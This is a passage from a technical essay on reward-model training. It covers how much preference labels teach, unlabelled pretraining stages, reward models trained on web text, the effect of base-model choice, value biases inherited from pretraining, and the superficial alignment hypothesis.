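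| Share of pairs on which a wrong feature agrees with the right one | Labels needed | Accuracy lost by picking it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 266 | 50 points |
| 90% | about 1,400 | 10 points |
| 99% | about 13,700 | 1 point |

Choosing between nearly identical features takes many labels but has little effect on accuracy. An efficient learner that only selects among features should therefore gain no more than about one percentage point of accuracy after its first 14,000 labels.

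Some pairs carry even less information. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and that labels on very similar responses may be noisy. Many pairs may also share a prompt. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), each prompt supplies 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set (600 comparisons) covers only two prompts.

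Developers use far more labels than these calculations suggest. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ten preference datasets from one training pipeline, with about 849,000 pairs in total. That doesn't prove that developers need so many, because labels can be cheap. At the paper's assumed prices, GPT-4o could label all of those pairs for about $2,000.

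By the same calculation, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, 100,000 labels carry at most 19,000 bits of information about the raters' standard, or about 2.4 kilobytes. A network can learn more than that from the text of the responses, but the labels alone couldn't specify a concept of a good response from scratch. Any distinction they create must have a short description in terms of what the network already computes.

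### Accuracy with more labels

Anthropic's 2021 experiments with preference pretraining produced an early set of learning curves. This extra stage trains a model on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning tasks included judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and making moral judgments. With 500 task-specific pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less.

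The form of the web comparisons affected accuracy. In one version, the model learned that response A beats response B. In the other, it learned that A with the tag "GOOD" beats A with the tag "BAD", and the reverse for B. Accuracy was about 5 points higher with the second version after training on 500 task-specific pairs, and 2 points higher after 5,000. The researchers think the first version teaches a fixed ranking, which the model has to unlearn if the new task ranks responses differently, while the second teaches the relevant features without tying them to such a rigid ranking. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this. If they are right, features learned from one group's votes transfer well to another task, but the weights on those features don't.

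The same project compared reward models with models that were trained only to imitate the better responses and then ranked responses by mean log-probability. The two methods were about equally accurate on whether code was correct and on most of the moral judgments, but the reward models were far better at predicting people's choices between summaries. This fits the pattern in the likelihood rankings and prompted judgments, where preference labels helped more with predicting people's choices than with recognising errors.

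A more recent experiment suggests that ordinary reward-model training wastes much of the information in its labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, added a stage that uses pairs of responses without their labels. The model reads a request and learns to write both responses, with no indication of which is better. It then learns from labelled pairs to answer "A" or "B". In one test, the researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries after different kinds of unlabelled training:

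| Unlabelled training | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 pairs, with summaries filtered out | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

The unlabelled pairs can't show which summaries people prefer, yet training on them raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.7% with the same 5,000 labels. The low score therefore came from how the training used the labels, not from a lack of information in them. Pairs of summaries could have taught the model something new about summaries, but 11 of the 18 points came from pairs that contained no summaries. It seems more likely that much of the unlabelled training made the model's existing features easier to use.

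A reward model trained on all 92,000 summary labels reached 77.8%, only about 3 points more than the best result with 5,000, which is close to what selection predicts. Wang and colleagues also highlight a model that reached 75.6% with 3,000 summary labels, but it had apparently been trained first on a general preference dataset of 400,000 pairs. All of their models started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama that had already had preference training, so none of these results is free of earlier preference training.

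These findings make it more likely that slow selection explains some of the 10 points Shrivastava and colleagues gained by going from about 2,000 labels to 30,000. Repeating their experiment with an unlabelled first stage would help test this. If the gain mostly disappeared, selection would explain the results after all.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* covers a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and starts from Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. One large reward model supplied all the labels, so disagreement between raters can't be why more data is needed. A square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the results well across model sizes and levels of label noise. But the curve doesn't directly measure ranking accuracy, because the study measured how much each reward model improved the responses selected with it.

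### Reward models trained on web text

Fan and colleagues trained reward models without any human judgments. They cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. The reward models learned to score the true continuation of an opening above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages yields 992 comparisons, so the full training run of 11 million tokens provided about 220,000.

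The scores that this training aims for have a simple form. Suppose one of two continuations, r₁ and r₂, really follows the opening p, and the other comes from elsewhere in the corpus. The odds that r₁ is the real one are

$$\frac{P(r_1\mid p)\,P(r_2)}{P(r_2\mid p)\,P(r_1)}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of these odds, which means that

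$$s(p,r) = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r)} + c(p)$$

where c(p) depends only on the opening. Apart from that term and a penalty that keeps the scores small, this is the quantity that Anthropic's 2021 test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness computed from a language model's own probabilities. Next-token training already estimates both probabilities in the ratio. The extra training therefore mostly teaches the network to output, as a single number, something that its probabilities already imply. In principle, this exposes a concept and doesn't add one.

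The results support this interpretation, though the exposed concept is weak. On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25%, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B rose by 7.7 points to 36.2%. Its accuracy rose by 16.1 points on maths and 5.4 on safety. Mathematical web pages contain few refusals of harmful requests, so the gain on safety probably came from features the model already had. But a Skywork reward model trained on preference labels scored 84.1%, so how well a continuation fits its context is only a small part of what the benchmark tests.

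After web-text training, the 3B model scored 65.6% on the original RewardBench. Garg and colleagues got 66.3% from the same base model by asking it whether each response was good, though they weighted the subsets slightly differently. The 1B model scored 60.0% with web-text training and 47.0% with prompting. This suggests that web-text training and prompting can draw on similar knowledge, and that the smaller model responds poorly to prompts.

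The gains are less impressive because Fan and colleagues report the highest point on each learning curve, and finding that point requires the benchmark's labels. The gains also depend on where the passages are split. Allowing splits in the middle of a sentence gave the 7.7-point gain, while splitting only between sentences gave a gain of 0.8 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the first method keeping more passages from the same page in a batch, which makes the wrong continuations harder to reject. Part of the gain could also come from learning to recognise the second half of a broken sentence.

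They also used the scores for reinforcement learning. Before this training, a small Llama chatbot solved 26.8% of problems on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training it with a web-text reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its accuracy to 42.0%. As a control, they used a version of that reward model with a randomly initialised output layer and no reward training, which raised accuracy to 39.9%. The web text therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

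### The same labels with different starting models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters on the same small preference dataset. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3 to 14%. The starting models' scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted much of the variation. A formula using each model's size and its results on two coding tests, a toxicity test and an instruction-following test estimated its RewardBench score to within about 3 points on average. So when the labels are fixed, a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on what its starting model could already do.

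They also compared several versions of one model. The developers of Tülu 3, an open chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, released a copy after each stage of its training. Each row below shows the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model that started from a different version and trained on the same labels:

| Starting model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
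| Tülu 3 after demonstrations | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 after final reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

With a small preference dataset, the base model did well on ordinary chat and fairly well on reasoning, but not on safety or on chat pairs designed to be tricky. Most of the improvement on those came from demonstrations, which contain no comparisons. This makes sense for safety, since a demonstration of a refusal shows which requests to refuse, just as a preference label would. The result also means demonstrations can carry information about preferences, because their writers choose what a good response looks like.

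The preference labels used in DPO didn't help the later reward model, whose average score fell by 2.6 points. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later training stages focus on human preferences and somewhat weaken other abilities. They had separate copies from each stage for only one chatbot, so this may not hold generally.

### Freedom and love

Two reward models can be equally accurate on a benchmark and still rank other responses differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences in ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Six started from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma 2.

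They used 54 prompts, half of which were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half of which asked about the worst thing. They had each reward model score words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

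When asked about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked about the worst thing. If a model simply favoured certain words, it would rank them higher for both questions. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

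A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. The Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher for the best thing, while the Gemma models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity also appeared for the worst thing, so some of them may reflect a bias towards the words themselves.

#### The same split before reward training

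The split could have come from the developers' different preference datasets, so Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same kinds of words, and found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned versions and the base models. The base models had no preference training, so labels can't have caused the split directly. Chatbot text in the pretraining data could still have contributed.

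They also treated the two models' log-ratio as an implicit reward, which is possible for any two models. The plain ratio gives absurd results for single tokens. If one model gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁹, the log-ratio is 6.9. For a real answer with probabilities of 20% and 50%, it is only 0.9. They therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

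$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token now scores about 0.000000003, and the real answer scores 0.32. A test of this measure used a copy of Gemma trained to answer with one of ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

"Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for "the greatest thing ever" when p came from the instruction-tuned Gemma and q from the instruction-tuned Llama. Only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so it doesn't look like a weakness of small models that better training would remove.

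#### What training on identical labels changes

To see how much preference labels change this split, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset, and the other used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

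In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. At 16 pairs per step, that is about 64,000 pairs, less than one pass through the data. The gap then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578, and a second pass did not close it.

In the Unified Feedback runs, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the labels mattered little. The researchers also added Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with the other two models didn't close even with about 100,000 pairs, and in the Skywork runs it widened, if anything.

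A lasting gap means that the labels leave part of the concept undetermined. Both reward models learned from the same pairs, so if one ranks "freedom" higher and the other "love", the difference must come from the starting models. Preference datasets presumably contain few pairs that bear on this choice, and the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the scores of responses that resemble those in the data. For other responses, a reward model's scores depend on the features it started with. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour responses from their own model family even when the preference data is identical, which probably has a similar cause.

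However, the two concepts kept moving closer together as the number of labels rose from 13,000 to 106,000. This narrowing is evidence against pure selection, which would have left each model with its own version of the concept after a few hundred labels. During training, the Gemma reward model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". Both models represented both kinds of value from the start, so the labels seem to have changed the weights on existing concepts without creating new ones.

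Both starting models in these runs had already been through instruction tuning and preference training, but the split in the base models makes this an unlikely cause of the gap. The training curves come from only one prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers also trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the whole network, which may have preserved more of the starting model than full training would.

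Christian and colleagues also examined two released reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, whose developers had trained them on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two was still large, but this may be largely due to the training method. It included a term that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which could easily have preserved its values too.

### How superficial tuning is

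Researchers have had a similar debate about tuning as a whole. In 2023, LIMA showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 example responses was enough to make a good chatbot. It proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. This is now known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model wrote. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". When the chat model answered a question about the smallest breed of dog with "Chihuahua", that was also the base model's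 first choice.

These figures overstate how similar the two models would be in use, because the base model saw the chat model's preceding text at each position. If every token had an independent 22.3% chance of differing from the base model's first choice, a base model writing alone would diverge from the chat model's answer after three or four tokens on average. Differences were more common early in the response, so it would probably diverge sooner. A single token can also change everything that follows, as when "cannot" starts a refusal.

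Lin and colleagues also got good answers from untuned base models by giving them instructions and three example responses. With this prompt, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions. But the researchers had rewritten the examples to be detailed, polite and well organised, because people tend to prefer ChatGPT's style. The examples therefore contain some of the same information as preference labels.

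*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis measurable by defining a task's complexity, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, so the paper's measurements are upper limits on complexity.

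Some of the programs are very short. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained OLMo 3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on GSM8K's school maths problems. The best scores on following precise instructions required over a megabyte. Tuning greatly reduced the number of bits needed for good performance. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the tuned version improved little beyond 10,000 bits. Part of that drop may be because the tuning data included the GSM8K training problems.

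Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), object that performance usually keeps improving with more tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score, so tuning can be superficial up to a certain score but not above it. The learning curves for reward models fit this reply fairly well. On summaries, a reward model trained on 5,000 labels and some unlabelled text came within about 3 points of one trained on 92,000 labels, but it took around 100,000 labels to bring Llama's and Gemma's values closer together.

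*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that tuning changes only the format. It tested whether models could tell if an AI had written a text. The models' internal representations distinguished AI-written texts from others, but their answers often ranked the two in the wrong order, and the study links this decline in accuracy to tuning. The cause involved weights in the network's early layers, not just the output format, and changed how the models used their representation of the text when processing the question. In some models, less of the relevant information reached the point where the model gives its answer. Similar damage might explain why reward models built on Tülu 3 did worse after DPO than before it, although Ahrabian and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal representations.
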